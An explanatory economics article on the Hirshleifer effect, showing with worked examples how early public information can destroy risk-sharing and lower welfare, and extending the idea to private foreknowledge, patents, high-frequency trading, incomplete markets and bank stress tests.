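# The Hirshleifer effect: how public information can destroy risk-sharing and lower welfare

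## How early news removes insurance

The Hirshleifer effect is a loss of welfare that occurs when public information arrives before people have traded or insured. Once everyone knows how a risk has turned out, people can no longer share it. Extra information can't hurt a person deciding alone, who can always ignore it, but in a market the other side also hears the news and changes the terms it offers. The effect is named after the economist Jack Hirshleifer, whose 1971 paper *The Private and Social Value of Information* described a community whose members would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet about the future.

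### Two farmers

Suppose two farmers grow corn, and both think next year is equally likely to be wet or dry. The first farms sandy upland and harvests 200 bushels in a wet year and 80 in a dry one. The second farms a flood plain and harvests 80 bushels in a wet year and 200 in a dry one. Neither can store corn, dig ditches or plant something else. They can only trade their harvests, and economists call this a pure exchange economy.

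Both farmers dislike risk. Each farmer's utility from consuming *c* bushels is the natural logarithm of *c*, so an extra bushel adds more utility when the farmer has fewer. Going from 80 bushels to 160, for example, adds as much utility as going from 160 to 320.

If the farmers meet before anybody knows the weather, they can trade state claims, which are contracts that pay only if a particular state of the world occurs. A "wet claim" pays one bushel if the year is wet and nothing if it is dry. The first farmer in effect starts with 200 wet claims and 80 dry claims, and the second with 80 wet and 200 dry. The claims trade one for one because wet and dry years are equally likely and the two harvests add up to 280 bushels in either. The first farmer trades 60 wet claims for 60 dry ones. Each farmer then holds 140 claims of each kind and will eat 140 bushels whether the year is wet or dry.

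Now suppose a perfectly reliable forecaster announces the weather on the morning before they meet. If the forecaster announces "wet", dry claims become worthless, and the flood-plain farmer has nothing else to offer in return for help in a wet year. The upland farmer therefore has no reason to give up any bushels. They don't trade, and the upland farmer eats 200 bushels while the flood-plain farmer eats 80. If the forecaster announces "dry", they don't trade either, and the amounts are reversed.

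To compare the two cases, look at them from the day before the announcement. Each farmer then faces an even chance of 200 or 80, and the expected utility is

½ ln 200 + ½ ln 80 = 4.840,

against ln 140 = 4.942 under the contract. The certain amount that would give a utility of 4.840 is √(200 × 80), or 126.5 bushels. The early announcement therefore costs each farmer the equivalent of 13.5 bushels, nearly a tenth of what they would otherwise have had. No corn has gone missing. The total is still 280, and each farmer still eats 140 on average. The whole loss comes from the way the corn falls between good years and bad, and a farmer indifferent to risk would not feel it.

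### Why the lucky farmer agrees

The announcement lowers both farmers' ex ante welfare, meaning their expected utility judged before any news arrives, even though one of them ends up with 200 bushels instead of 140. At that point the upland farmer does not know which way the announcement will go. Good news would add 60 bushels and raise utility by 0.357, while bad news would take away 60 bushels and lower utility by 0.560. Because the two outcomes are equally likely, the announcement reduces the upland farmer's expected utility. The same is true for the other farmer, so both would vote against it.

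Once the forecaster has said "wet", the upland farmer will be delighted by the early news. The farmer was still right to want insurance beforehand, just as a householder whose house never burns down was right to buy fire insurance, despite ending up poorer for it. Because the forecast makes one farmer a winner and the other a loser, the claim that early news makes everyone worse off holds only for people who do not yet know which they will be.

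### A forecast that is sometimes wrong

Real forecasts leave some doubt, and the farmers can still insure each other against the remaining risk. Suppose a forecast that is right 75% of the time predicts a wet year. The combined harvest is the same in wet and dry years, so the price of each claim matches its probability. A wet claim now costs three quarters of a sure bushel and a dry claim one quarter. The upland crop is worth 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 80 = 170 sure bushels, and the flood-plain crop 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 200 = 110. The upland farmer sells 30 wet claims and buys 90 dry ones with the proceeds. Whether the year is wet or dry, the upland farmer then eats 170 bushels and the flood-plain farmer eats 110.

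Both are now fully protected against the forecast being wrong, but neither is protected against an unfavorable forecast. Before the forecast, each faced an even chance of 170 or 110 bushels, which is worth as much as a guaranteed √(170 × 110), or 136.7 bushels.

| What the farmers hear before they trade | What each consumes | Certain amount of equal value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 | 140 |
| A forecast right 75% of the time | 170 or 110 | 136.7 |
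| A forecast right 90% of the time | 188 or 92 | 131.5 |
| The actual weather | 200 or 80 | 126.5 |

A forecast that is right with probability *q* leaves one farmer with 140 + 60(2*q* − 1) bushels and the other with 140 − 60(2*q* − 1). The loss grows roughly with the square of 2*q* − 1, so a forecast barely better than a coin toss causes almost no loss, and the 75% forecast causes about a quarter of the loss that certain news does.

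Gottardi and Rahi (2007), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, explain the mechanism in terms of budgets. A person who trades before any news has one budget constraint covering every state, and can give up corn in a good state to pay for corn in a bad one. After the news, they have a separate budget for each possible announcement. The upland farmer has 170 sure bushels to spend if the forecast is "wet" and 110 if it is "dry", and cannot use any of the 170 to add to the 110. If the forecast is perfect, each budget is just the farmer's harvest in that weather.

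### The argument from timing

Both farmers could avoid the loss by meeting a day earlier. Hirshleifer's argument depends on this point, though he made it in prose, without a worked example of two people with opposite risks.

Hirshleifer studied what he called foreknowledge, which is early knowledge of something that everyone will learn in time anyway, such as next year's weather. He separated private information, which a single person has, from public information, which everyone has. The forecaster who speaks to both farmers at once supplies public information. If the forecaster told only one of them, the information would be private, and private foreknowledge can earn its owner a large profit at other people's expense. The loss in the farmers' example occurs without any such advantage, since both farmers hear the same forecast at the same moment and neither deceives the other.

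In the numerical example that Hirshleifer worked through, everyone is identical. Each person has the same beliefs, the same logarithmic utility and 100 units of corn today, and next year will have 200 units in the good state (probability 0.6) or 80 in the bad state (probability 0.4). Measured in today's corn, a claim to one unit in the good state costs 0.3 and a claim to one unit in the bad state costs 0.5. If a public announcement reveals that the good state is coming, the first price rises to 0.5 and the second falls to zero. If it reveals that the bad state is coming, the first price falls to zero and the second rises to 1.25. Nobody wants to trade at the old prices or the new ones, so everybody eats their own harvest, and expected utility is 9.5370 with or without the announcement. Hirshleifer concluded that such a community should pay nothing for the news.

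Early public news therefore neither helps nor harms identical people. Their harvests all fail in the same year, so they could not have insured each other. The news leaves the two farmers worse off because their harvests fail in different years, and without it each could have covered the other's loss.

In the fifth section of his article, Hirshleifer considered two possible orders of events for people with different endowments. In the first, the news comes out before any trading, while people still hold their initial endowments. News that favours one state enriches people who hold many claims on it and spares those who would have bought claims on the other state. But nobody can know in advance which state the news will favour, so the prospect of an announcement adds a second, "distributive" risk to the original risk about the harvest. People who dislike risk would pay the knowledgeable outsider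 not to speak before the market opens. In the farmers' case, each would give up to 13.5 bushels, or 27 between them. Hirshleifer added that the conclusion would need some modification where people can also produce, since early news then helps them invest in the right things.

In the second order of events, people trade to the positions that suit them best, then the news comes out, and then the market reopens. The farmers have signed their contract and each holds 140 wet claims and 140 dry claims when the forecaster announces a wet year. A wet claim, worth half a sure bushel the day before, is now worth a whole one, and a dry claim is worth nothing. Because each farmer holds the same number of both, each still eats 140 bushels, and their original endowments no longer matter. Under pure exchange, they therefore have no reason to pay to have the news released or withheld. This holds as long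 as people have traded only to cover their risks. Those who have also bet on their own opinions will want the news to come out, since each expects it to prove them right.

*The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) quotes Marshall, a later economist who reached the same two conclusions, that news has no value to people who have already insured against its impact and does harm if it arrives before people can insure. Marshall considered delaying the news as well as suppressing it. People who would otherwise get the news before they could insure would pay just to have it delayed, because the farmers need only enough time to sign their insurance contracts.

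### Which order is more realistic

Hirshleifer thought the second, arguing that trading and the production of information both go on continuously and that at any moment the market has already allowed for whatever is publicly known. On this view, the harmful case is mainly useful for showing how people react to public information.

That is a reasonable description of a busy futures market, where someone worried about next year's price can hedge against it today. It fits less well where no market in the risk exists, or where people had no warning that news was coming. Hatchondo reports a case in which traders in the same market seem to have had time to hedge before some announcements but not others. Since 1994 the US Federal Reserve had routinely announced its interest-rate changes on dates published in advance, but in January and April 2001 it cut rates well ahead of the next scheduled meeting.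 Banerjee and Seccia found abnormally heavy trading in interest-rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings and nothing unusual before the two surprise cuts. They concluded that the surprises might have lowered welfare, if some of the heavy trading before scheduled meetings came from people hedging against a change in rates. Trading volume also includes bets on the decision, however, and losing the chance to bet is not the same as losing insurance.

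Later economists use Hirshleifer's name only for the case in which information arrives before trading. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, define the effect as the harm done when more information "in advance of trading" limits risk-sharing. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, is among those who have proved theorems about when this harm occurs.

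### A small part of a paper about something else

The economist Jacques Drèze probably noticed before Hirshleifer that information can have a negative value. Hatchondo credits Drèze with the point and regards Hirshleifer as having put it into a model of a whole market. Dionne (1987), in a review of Drèze's *Essays on Economic Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes one chapter as a translation of a 1960 article in French by Drèze that includes cases in which information has a negative value. That article predates Hirshleifer's paper, which cites a later article by Drèze and Franco Modigliani but not the 1960 one.

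The 1971 article grew out of a March 1967 working paper, *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1967). There Hirshleifer already used the corn example with identical people, with the same harvests, probabilities and prices as in the 1971 article, and concluded that public news is worth nothing to them. The working paper does not contain the argument about people with different endowments and about news before or after trading, which he added between then and 1971. The published article abridges a longer report he wrote in that period, dated April 1970.

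Even in the 1971 article, the harmful case takes up only about two paragraphs of fourteen pages, and Hirshleifer states the result without deriving it. His summary mentions people's aversion to public information, but he thinks an opposing force is "probably more important". People who disagree will each expect the news to prove their own bets right, and together they may spend far too much on producing it. Most of the article is about such incentives, especially how much a person will spend to learn something before others do. The working paper had the same emphasis. Its abstract ends with the advice that government should support industrial research less and industrial espionage more, because private researchers already seek too much information, while spreading what they find is likely to benefit society.

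## Private knowledge that pays its owner and not society

In Hirshleifer's community of identical people, news about next year's harvest is worth nothing when it is public but a great deal to one person who gets it alone. As before, each person has 100 units of corn today and will have 200 in the good state (probability 0.6) or 80 in the bad state. Claims on corn in those states cost 0.3 and 0.5 respectively.

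### One person who knows

Suppose one person learns for certain that the good state is coming. That person's 80 bad-state claims are now worthless, but nobody else knows this, so the claims still sell for 0.5 each. The sale brings in 40 units, which buy 133.3 good-state claims, and next year the person eats 333.3 units instead of 200. If the person instead learns that the bad state is coming, they sell 200 good-state claims for 60 units, buy 120 bad-state claims and eat 200 units instead of 80. Before the news arrives, the prospect of being the only one to hear it raises the person's expected utility from 9.5370 to 10.2100.

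Utility here is the logarithm of today's consumption plus the expected logarithm of next year's, so multiplying consumption by *k* at both dates and in both states adds 2 ln *k* to utility. The secret news adds 0.6730, which corresponds to a *k* of 1.40. The news is therefore as good for its owner as having 40% more corn today and next year, whichever state occurs.

The informed person can do even better by speculating. In Hirshleifer's example, the speculator puts everything, including today's corn, into good-state claims. The endowment is worth 200 units and buys 666.7 claims at 0.3 each. When the news comes out, the price rises to 0.5 and the claims are worth 333.3 units. The speculator sells half of them, eats 166.7 units today and keeps the other 333.3 claims for next year.

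| What the person knows | Corn today and next year, good state | Corn today and next year, bad state | Expected utility | Equivalent gain in corn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100, 200 | 100, 80 | 9.5370 | none |
| The state, along with everyone else | 100, 200 | 100, 80 | 9.5370 | none |
| The state, alone | 100, 333.3 | 100, 200 | 10.2100 | 40% |
| The state, alone, and speculates | 166.7, 333.3 | 250, 200 | 10.8830 | 96% |

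A speculator who holds 666.7 claims on next year's corn has nothing to eat today and has to sell some of them. If the price were still 0.3, selling half would bring in 100 units, leaving the speculator with 100 today and 333.3 next year, the same as an informed person who had not speculated. All the extra profit comes from the jump in price when other people hear the news. The speculator therefore wants the news to stay secret during the buying and become public immediately afterwards.

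The community has no more corn than before, so these gains must come from other people. When the good state is coming, they give up 66.7 units today and 133.3 next year in exchange for 80 claims that will turn out to be worthless. Split among a thousand neighbours, that is a fifth of a unit each, which few would notice.

Such profits give everyone a reason to spend heavily on forecasts. A person who alone could get the news would give up as much as 29% of all consumption for it, even without speculating. But if everyone buys the same forecast, prices adjust at once and nobody gains, while the labour and materials used to make it are gone. Hirshleifer compared this spending to mining gold for use as money, since prices rise to match the extra gold and the community can buy no more than before.

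Hirshleifer thought that selling the news might pay better than speculating on it, because the seller's own wealth would no longer limit the profit. But it is hard to prove that the news is real, since anyone can claim to know the future.

### When people can invest

So far, people could act on the news only by trading. Hirshleifer next let each person make one small investment. A person who gives up one unit of corn today can get 2.5 extra units next year in either the good state or the bad state, but not both. At the original prices, the good-state investment returns claims worth 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 of a unit, which is less than the one unit given up. The bad-state investment returns 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Everyone therefore chooses the bad-state investment and ends up with 99 units today and, next year, 200 in the good state or 82.5 in the bad state.

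If a public announcement reveals that the good state is coming, bad-state claims become worthless, so everyone invests for the good state. This investment produces more corn, and each person eats 202.5 units next year instead of 200.

If only one person knows that the good state will occur, prices do not move, and that person still invests for the bad state. This investment yields 2½ bad-state claims, which sell for 1.25 units, enough to buy 4.2 good-state claims. Investing directly in the good state yields only 2½. The informed person makes a large profit by producing claims that will turn out to be worthless and selling them to people who do not know that, but the community's corn still goes into the wrong investment.

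By the same conversion as before, public news is now worth about 0.4% more corn to each person, and private news is worth about 40% more to the one who has it. The gap is this large partly because Hirshleifer made the investment so small. Public news would be worth much more if people could replant whole fields in response to it.

Speculation can also do some good here. A speculator who buys claims and then publishes the news before others have invested will redirect their investments, even if the speculator only wants to raise the price of those claims. Hirshleifer therefore concluded that spreading information is useful where people can produce. Whether the benefit covers the cost of finding and spreading the information depends on the case.

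### Horse races and alloys

People will also pay for information of little use to society when each of them wrongly expects to profit from it. Hirshleifer regarded a horse race as research into which horse is fastest. Suppose the race costs $100 to run, and knowing the fastest horse is worth $5 to society because it improves breeding. An owner who is sure of winning expects to make $90 from bets, too little to pay for the race alone. Two such owners expect $180 between them and will share the cost. They can't both be right, and one's winnings are the other's losses. Leaving aside the pleasure of watching, the race costs society $95 more than it is worth.

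Foreknowledge is knowing early what will become known anyway, such as next year's weather or the winner of a scheduled race. Discovery is learning a fact that would stay hidden unless someone looked for it. Hirshleifer's example is whether an alloy can exist with a melting point high enough to make thermonuclear power extremely cheap. Finding one could give people cheap power that they would otherwise never have had.

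Before announcing the discovery, the researcher who finds the alloy can trade in anything whose price it will change, just as the person who knows next year's harvest can. The potential trading profit is a reason to do the research in addition to whatever the alloy itself would earn, and Hirshleifer argued that the two together might lead people to spend more on research than it is worth to society.

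### Whether inventors earn too little or too much

Economists had usually argued that the private rewards for producing knowledge are too small rather than too large. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) held that a free enterprise economy spends too little on research because research is risky and inventors collect only part of what their inventions are worth. Insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. If tests show that a certain metal resists heat, the result helps everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance and researchers who later test similar metals, but no patent system could let the inventor charge them all. Selling the knowledge is hard too, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay.

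Even a perfect royalty system would keep some people from using an invention by charging for it. This is inefficient because, once the invention exists, letting one more person use it costs almost nothing. Arrow concluded that reaching the best level of research, especially basic research, would require funding from government or some other body that does not have to make a profit.

He also showed that an inventor's royalties from an invention that cuts production costs never exceed the benefit to society. Suppose an invention cuts a competitive industry's unit cost from $10 to $8. The inventor can charge producers up to $2 a unit, and if that is the most profitable royalty, the price stays at $10 and the inventor collects the entire saving. If the invention cuts costs so much that the inventor earns more by letting the price fall below $10, customers get some of the benefit, and society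 gains more than the inventor earns.

That result counts only royalties, but Hirshleifer pointed out that inventors can also trade on what they know. His example was Eli Whitney, who in 1794 patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds. Whitney and his partners spent years suing people who copied it, mostly without success. But Whitney was also the first to know that the cotton business was about to change. The gin affected the prices of cotton, land that could grow it, enslaved people, and sites along the routes by which cotton would travel. Whitney could have bought or sold any of these before others understood how the gin would affect them.

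Hirshleifer called the saving in production the invention's technological effect, and the gains and losses from price changes its pecuniary effects. An inventor who captured the entire saving through a patent and also speculated successfully would earn more than the invention was worth to society.

Hirshleifer called his position on patents "agnostic", since trading profits might be more than enough to reward inventors or far too little. An inventor may have little money to speculate with. Whitney also could not be certain that cotton would get cheaper, because many other things affect its price, and there was no way to insure against all of them. An invention's usefulness and its effect on prices can also differ in size. A minor change in locomotive design might lead a railway to choose a different route, which would make some landowners rich and ruin others.

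In *Hirshleifer on the Private and Social Value of Information*, the economist David Glasner argues that Hirshleifer was still too generous to patents. Letting an inventor collect all the savings from an invention forever is the right reward only if nobody else would ever have made it. If someone else would have made it five years later, the inventor has given society only five years of savings. Patents also make research more expensive for later inventors who need to build on earlier work.

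### Prices that others can use

In Hirshleifer's example, the one informed person trades too little to affect prices, so nobody else learns anything until that person speaks. Defenders of financial trading reply that real informed traders move prices, and that other people use those prices to decide what to build and plant. In the production example, if informed buying pushed the price of a good-state claim from 0.3 to above 0.4, investing for the good state would become profitable, and people would switch to it without an announcement.

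*The Social Cost of Finance* (2013) quotes the economist John Cochrane on two opposing problems. Informed traders push the price up as they buy, so they capture only part of the value of what they know and may do too little research. But the first trader to use a piece of news takes most of the profit, so traders may also spend too much on being first. Cochrane thought it was a waste to bring news to the market a few minutes early.

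The economists Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny also granted that trading probably makes prices more accurate, but *The Allocation of Talent to Financial Trading* quotes them as writing in 1991 that "transfers are the main source of returns in trading." The strength of the defence depends on how much earlier the price moves and whether anyone makes a useful decision in the meantime. Farmers can change what they plant if they learn of a drought a month early, but not if they learn of it only a millionth of a second early.

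### How large the gap is

Some trading firms compete over millionths of a second. When the price of a stock-index future changes in Chicago, offers to trade related shares elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast firms race to accept those offers before the traders who made them can cancel. These races are hard to see in ordinary exchange records, which leave out the losers' failed attempts. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained all the messages, including failed attempts, between traders and the London Stock Exchange concerning the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

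Aquilina and colleagues found an average of 537 races a day in each of the 100 largest companies' shares. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares. The winner was most often 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead. They estimated that winning a race was worth about £2 on average, by comparing the price in each race with the market price shortly afterwards. Extending the results to stock markets worldwide, they estimated total winnings of about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

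The firms compete for that $5 billion, most of which comes from other traders. The study did not measure the loss to society, which is what the firms spend on faster cables, specialised hardware and skilled staff to win the money. The races also make trading more expensive for everyone else, because traders who post offers charge more to cover their losses to faster firms. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut this cost of trading by 17%. Exchanges could end them by collecting orders over short intervals and matching them together, so that being slightly faster no longer helped.

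Expertise in judging borrowers is more useful than speed, because it can help good companies raise money. Kurlat (2016), in *The Social Value of Financial Expertise*, estimated how much of the last dollar that experts earn from it reflects a gain to society. In Kurlat's model, buyers cannot perfectly tell good assets from bad and pay less for all of them as a result, so some owners of good assets refuse to sell. Better-informed buyers raise the price and draw some of those owners in. The ratio of social to private value is

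*r* = *η*(1 − (1 − *f*)/*α*),

where *f* is the share of traded assets that turn out bad, *α* is the value buyers receive per dollar they spend, and *η* is the percentage by which trade in good assets grows when buyers have 1% more money. If *r* is below 1, the last dollar spent on expertise costs society more than it brings in.

Kurlat applied the formula to the banks that sold junk bonds, which are bonds from companies with a high risk of default. Of 585 bonds issued between 1987 and 1990, weighted by value, 9% defaulted. Banks' fees and related gains implied an *α* of 1.046. To estimate *η*, Kurlat used the changes in the market around the 1990 bankruptcy of Drexel Burnham Lambert, a bank that had handled over 40% of it, and got 1.13. These figures give

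*r* = 1.13 × (1 − 0.91/1.046) ≈ 0.15.

So only about 15 cents of the last dollar these banks earned from expertise was a gain to society, and the rest came from other people. Estimates using other periods ranged from 9 to 26 cents, and Kurlat's published 2019 version gives 16. For venture capital, which funds young companies, the 2016 paper found 64 to 83 cents.

The junk-bond estimate is rough because Drexel failed during a recession, which also affected bond sales and defaults. Kurlat acknowledged that this could make the estimate too high or too low. The formula also leaves out effects on anyone outside the trade, such as other companies that copy a successful start-up. It applies only to the last dollar spent, so it cannot show how much smaller the industry ought to be.

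Recent theory suggests cheaper information could make the problem worse. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives, in *Inefficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, find that as information gets cheaper, traders buy too much of it and trade too heavily on what they learn. A tax based only on an asset's price and the size of each person's trades generally cannot correct both mistakes. Correcting both is possible if the authorities can verify what information traders have bought, or if the tax varies with total trading in the market.

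In *The social value of information uncertainty*, Tolotti (2025) reaches a more favourable result with a model where investors choose how likely they are to become informed. Informed trading still interferes with risk-sharing, but it can raise welfare overall, especially when people have little need to insure one another.

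## When public information hurts and when it helps

David Blackwell proved in 1951 that free information never makes a person deciding alone worse off. That person's expected utility is at least as high with a finer set of information as with a coarser one (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013, *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*).

The theorem assumes that the news leaves the person's options unchanged. In a market, news changes prices and therefore what each person can afford. The flood-plain farmer cannot ignore a forecast of a wet year and still eat 140 bushels as planned, because the crop will no longer be worth enough to pay for that.

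News can still help people in a market make better choices, a gain that Gottardi and Rahi call the Blackwell effect. Early public news does harm overall when the Hirshleifer effect outweighs the Blackwell effect.

### Complete markets

Markets are complete when people can write a separate contract for every possible state of the world. In a pure exchange economy with complete markets, early news therefore makes no new trades possible. Schlee proved in 2001 that better information makes everyone in such an economy worse off, provided the economy has a representative agent, a fictitious person who owns all its wealth and whose demand for consumption in each state equals the combined demand of all the real people.

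Logarithmic utility gives a simple case. People who share this utility and the same beliefs each buy a fixed fraction of the total harvest, the same in every state. The fraction equals the share of the harvest that the person expects to grow, given what everyone knows when they trade. For the upland farmer, that share is one half before any news, 61% after a 75% reliable forecast of a wet year and 39% after a forecast of a dry one. Expected utility has two parts:

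E[ln consumption] = E[ln total harvest] + E[ln own share].

News does not change the harvest, so the first part stays the same. The farmer's share still averages one half, but it now varies with the forecast, which lowers its expected logarithm. The better the forecast, the more the share varies. The representative agent always owns the whole harvest, so the second part is zero with or without news. The agent is therefore indifferent to news that both real farmers would prefer to avoid.

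Economists often use a representative agent to keep their models manageable. Schlee warned that such a model might seriously misstate the value of better information in an economy with both production and risk-sharing, even if it performs well otherwise. Its estimate would include the extra output that forecasts make possible but leave out the insurance they destroy.

### Missing markets

When people cannot trade every risk, news can make up for some of the missing contracts. Gottardi and Rahi show this with an economy of two people and four equally likely states. With numbers chosen for convenience, each person grows 10 bushels on average, and their total is always 20. A large shock moves 2 bushels from one person's harvest to the other's, and a small shock moves 1.

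The two people can trade only two securities. The holder of the first receives 2 bushels in state 1 and gives up 1 bushel in state 3. The holder of the second receives 2 bushels in state 4 and gives up 1 in state 2. Each person's utility from *c* bushels is *c* − (*a*/2)*c*², where *a* is a small positive number. Average consumption is 10 in every case below, so expected utility depends only on the variance of consumption and falls by *a*/2 for each extra unit of variance.

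| State | Harvest of person A | A consumes, no news | A consumes, large shock announced first | A consumes, small shock announced first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11.4 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 8.2 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 9.8 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 12 | 11 |
| Variance | 5 | 1.4 | 4 | 1 |

Without news, A buys 1.2 units of the first security and sells 1.2 of the second. A then receives bushels in states 1 and 2, when the large shock hurts A, and gives them up in states 3 and 4. The trade achieves 90% of the possible gain from insuring the large shock. It doesn't insure the small shock, because any trade that evens out the small shock in states 1 and 2 makes it worse in states 3 and 4.

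An announcement about the large shock tells both people whether they are in states 1 and 2 or in states 3 and 4. They can now insure the small shock completely, but it is too late to insure the large one. Write *α* for the size of the large shock, *β* for the size of the small one, and *Λ* for the share of the gain from insuring the large shock that the securities fail to deliver. In units of *a*/2, each person's welfare changes by

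*β*² − (1 − *Λ*)*α*² = 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.6.

The gain of 1 is the Blackwell effect, and the loss of 3.6 is the Hirshleifer effect. With a large shock of 2 bushels, the small shock would have to exceed about 1.9 bushels for the announcement to raise welfare.

An announcement about the small shock instead separates states 1 and 4 from states 2 and 3. The two people can no longer insure the small shock, but they never could. Within each pair of states they can now insure the large shock fully, and welfare rises by

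*Λα*² = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

News about a risk that people already insure tends to hurt them, while news about a risk they can't insure can help them manage their other risks.

The harmful announcement becomes useful if people can trade both before and after it. A can buy 4/3 units of the first security and sell 4/3 of the second, hear which way the large shock went, and then trade again to remove the small one. Both people then consume 10 bushels in every state, which the two securities could not achieve without the news. News that comes after the first round of trading therefore makes both people better off here, whereas it made no difference with complete markets, as in Hirshleifer's second order of events.

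Gottardi and Rahi also prove that in nearly every economy with enough missing markets, some small change in public information would make everyone better off and another would make everyone worse off. For any choice of who gains and who loses, some small change in information would produce that result. The theorem requires many more possible states than securities, and not too many different kinds of people. It does not identify the helpful announcements, so a government that wanted to use it would need to know which risks people already insure.

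The loss arises because, in a market, whoever had good luck would refuse the trades that A and B would have made without the announcement once the news was out. A planner limited to the same two securities could give them those trades plus the ones they make after the announcement. That would cut the variance from 1.4 to 0.4, even when the announcement concerns the large shock.

### Acting on a warning

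Farmers who hear of a bad year in time can also prepare for it, as in Hirshleifer's production example. Suppose each of the two farmers can switch to a hardy crop that yields 90 bushels in any weather. If a perfect forecast arrives before planting, the farmer facing a bad year switches and gets 90 bushels instead of 80, which raises the two farmers' total harvest from 280 bushels to 290. But both are worse off ex ante, because an even chance of 200 or 90 bushels is worth the same to them as a certain 134, and insurance would have given them 140. The forecast would make them better off only if the hardy crop yielded more than 98 bushels.

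*The Two Faces of Information*, by Gaballo and Ordoñez, studies this trade-off in a model of a whole economy where people have no formal insurance contracts. Public information helps people insure themselves by letting them react to shocks, but it weakens the insurance they get from trading with one another, because nobody will take on a risk that everyone knows has gone badly. When trading protects people better than insuring themselves does, precise public information is undesirable even if it costs nothing. Gaballo and Ordoñez add that people would still trade too little risk if they were kept uninformed, because each person ignores the benefit their trading brings to others through the market.

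### Contracts that people can abandon

The farmers' contract works only if the farmer with the good harvest pays. In *Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information*, Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017) study insurance among households or small countries that can leave the arrangement at any time and live on their own income from then on. Those with high income today are the most tempted to leave, because they have to pay. They stay only if the insurance they will get later is worth more to them than the payment they would save.

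In the model, each country receives two signals about its income next period, one public and one private. A country that expects another good year needs insurance less and will demand better terms to stay. That gives a country with a poor private forecast a reason to pretend it has a good one. The terms of the insurance scheme have to make honesty worthwhile, which leaves less room for sharing risk.

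Better public signals therefore have two opposite effects. They cause the Hirshleifer effect, since countries with good public forecasts bargain for more and countries with bad ones get less. They also make it harder for a country to misrepresent what it knows, because others already know much of it. Denderski and Stoltenberg prove that the benefit outweighs the harm when private signals are precise enough. Better private signals always do harm, and better public signals do only harm when nobody has private information.

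To apply the model, Denderski and Stoltenberg compared 70 countries and found a U-shaped pattern. Countries with poor public data and countries with good public data shared risk with the rest of the world about equally well, while those in between did worse. They attribute the pattern mainly to differences in how much information countries keep private. They calculate that better public data would improve risk-sharing in every group, even though the left half of the U seems to suggest that a country with poor data should not improve it. Countries could achieve ten times as much by publishing what they privately know as the International Monetary Fund could by improving its growth forecasts.

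The factor of ten depends heavily on the model. Nobody can observe how much governments privately know about next year's growth, so Denderski and Stoltenberg chose the value that made the model reproduce the amount of risk-sharing in the data. If something else limits risk-sharing between countries, its effect would be wrongly attributed to private information.

### Bank stress tests

In a stress test, a regulator estimates how much capital each bank would have left after a severe recession. Banks share risks with one another and with investors, so publishing the results could leave weak banks with no one to share with. But investors who fear that most banks are weak may refuse to deal with any bank until they learn more.

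Goldstein and Leitner (2013) model both problems together in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*. A bank owns an asset whose eventual value is the sum of an amount the regulator can forecast and a random shock that nobody can forecast. The bank gets an extra benefit if it ends up with at least 1 unit of cash, for example because it can then repay a debt of 1 and stay in business. It can guarantee this by selling the asset beforehand for at least 1. If the best offer is below 1, the bank keeps the asset and hopes for a good shock, since selling would guarantee a shortfall. Investors pay what they expect the asset to be worth, given what the regulator has published.

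Suppose first that banks do not know their own forecasts. In good times, four banks have forecasts of 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and in bad times each forecast is 0.2 lower. The random shock is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. A bank with a forecast of 0.8 that keeps its asset has a 70% chance of ending up below 1.

| What the regulator publishes | Expected number of banks below 1, good times | Expected number of banks below 1, bad times |
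|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.4 |
| Every bank's forecast | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| The best choice of "pass" and "fail" grades | 0 | 0.9 |

In good times, the average forecast is 1.1. If the regulator says nothing, every bank can sell at that price and none falls short of 1. If the regulator publishes every forecast, the bank at 0.8 can no longer get a price of 1. Saying nothing is best for the same reason that the two farmers preferred not to learn the weather in advance.

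In bad times, the average forecast is 0.9. If the regulator discloses nothing, no bank can sell its asset for 1, not even the two with forecasts of at least 1. Publishing every forecast lets those two sell at that price. The regulator can help a third bank by instead giving the banks at 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 the same passing grade. Their forecasts average exactly 1, so investors will pay 1 for the asset of any bank that passed. The regulator gives the bank at 0.6 a failing grade because passing it too would pull the average below 1 and leave all four without insurance.

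The regulator has 0.2 units of surplus from the strongest bank to spend on weak ones. A bank with forecast *θ* below 1 uses up 1 − *θ* of the surplus, and passing it prevents a shortfall that would otherwise occur with probability Pr(shock < 1 − *θ*). The regulator should therefore pass the weak banks with the highest ratio

Pr(shock < 1 − *θ*) / (1 − *θ*).

The ratio is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for the bank at 0.8 and 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 for the bank at 0.6. With shocks like these, or normally distributed ones, the best rule is a cutoff. With some other distributions, the regulator would do better to pass the weakest banks and fail moderately weak ones, which would be hard to defend in public.

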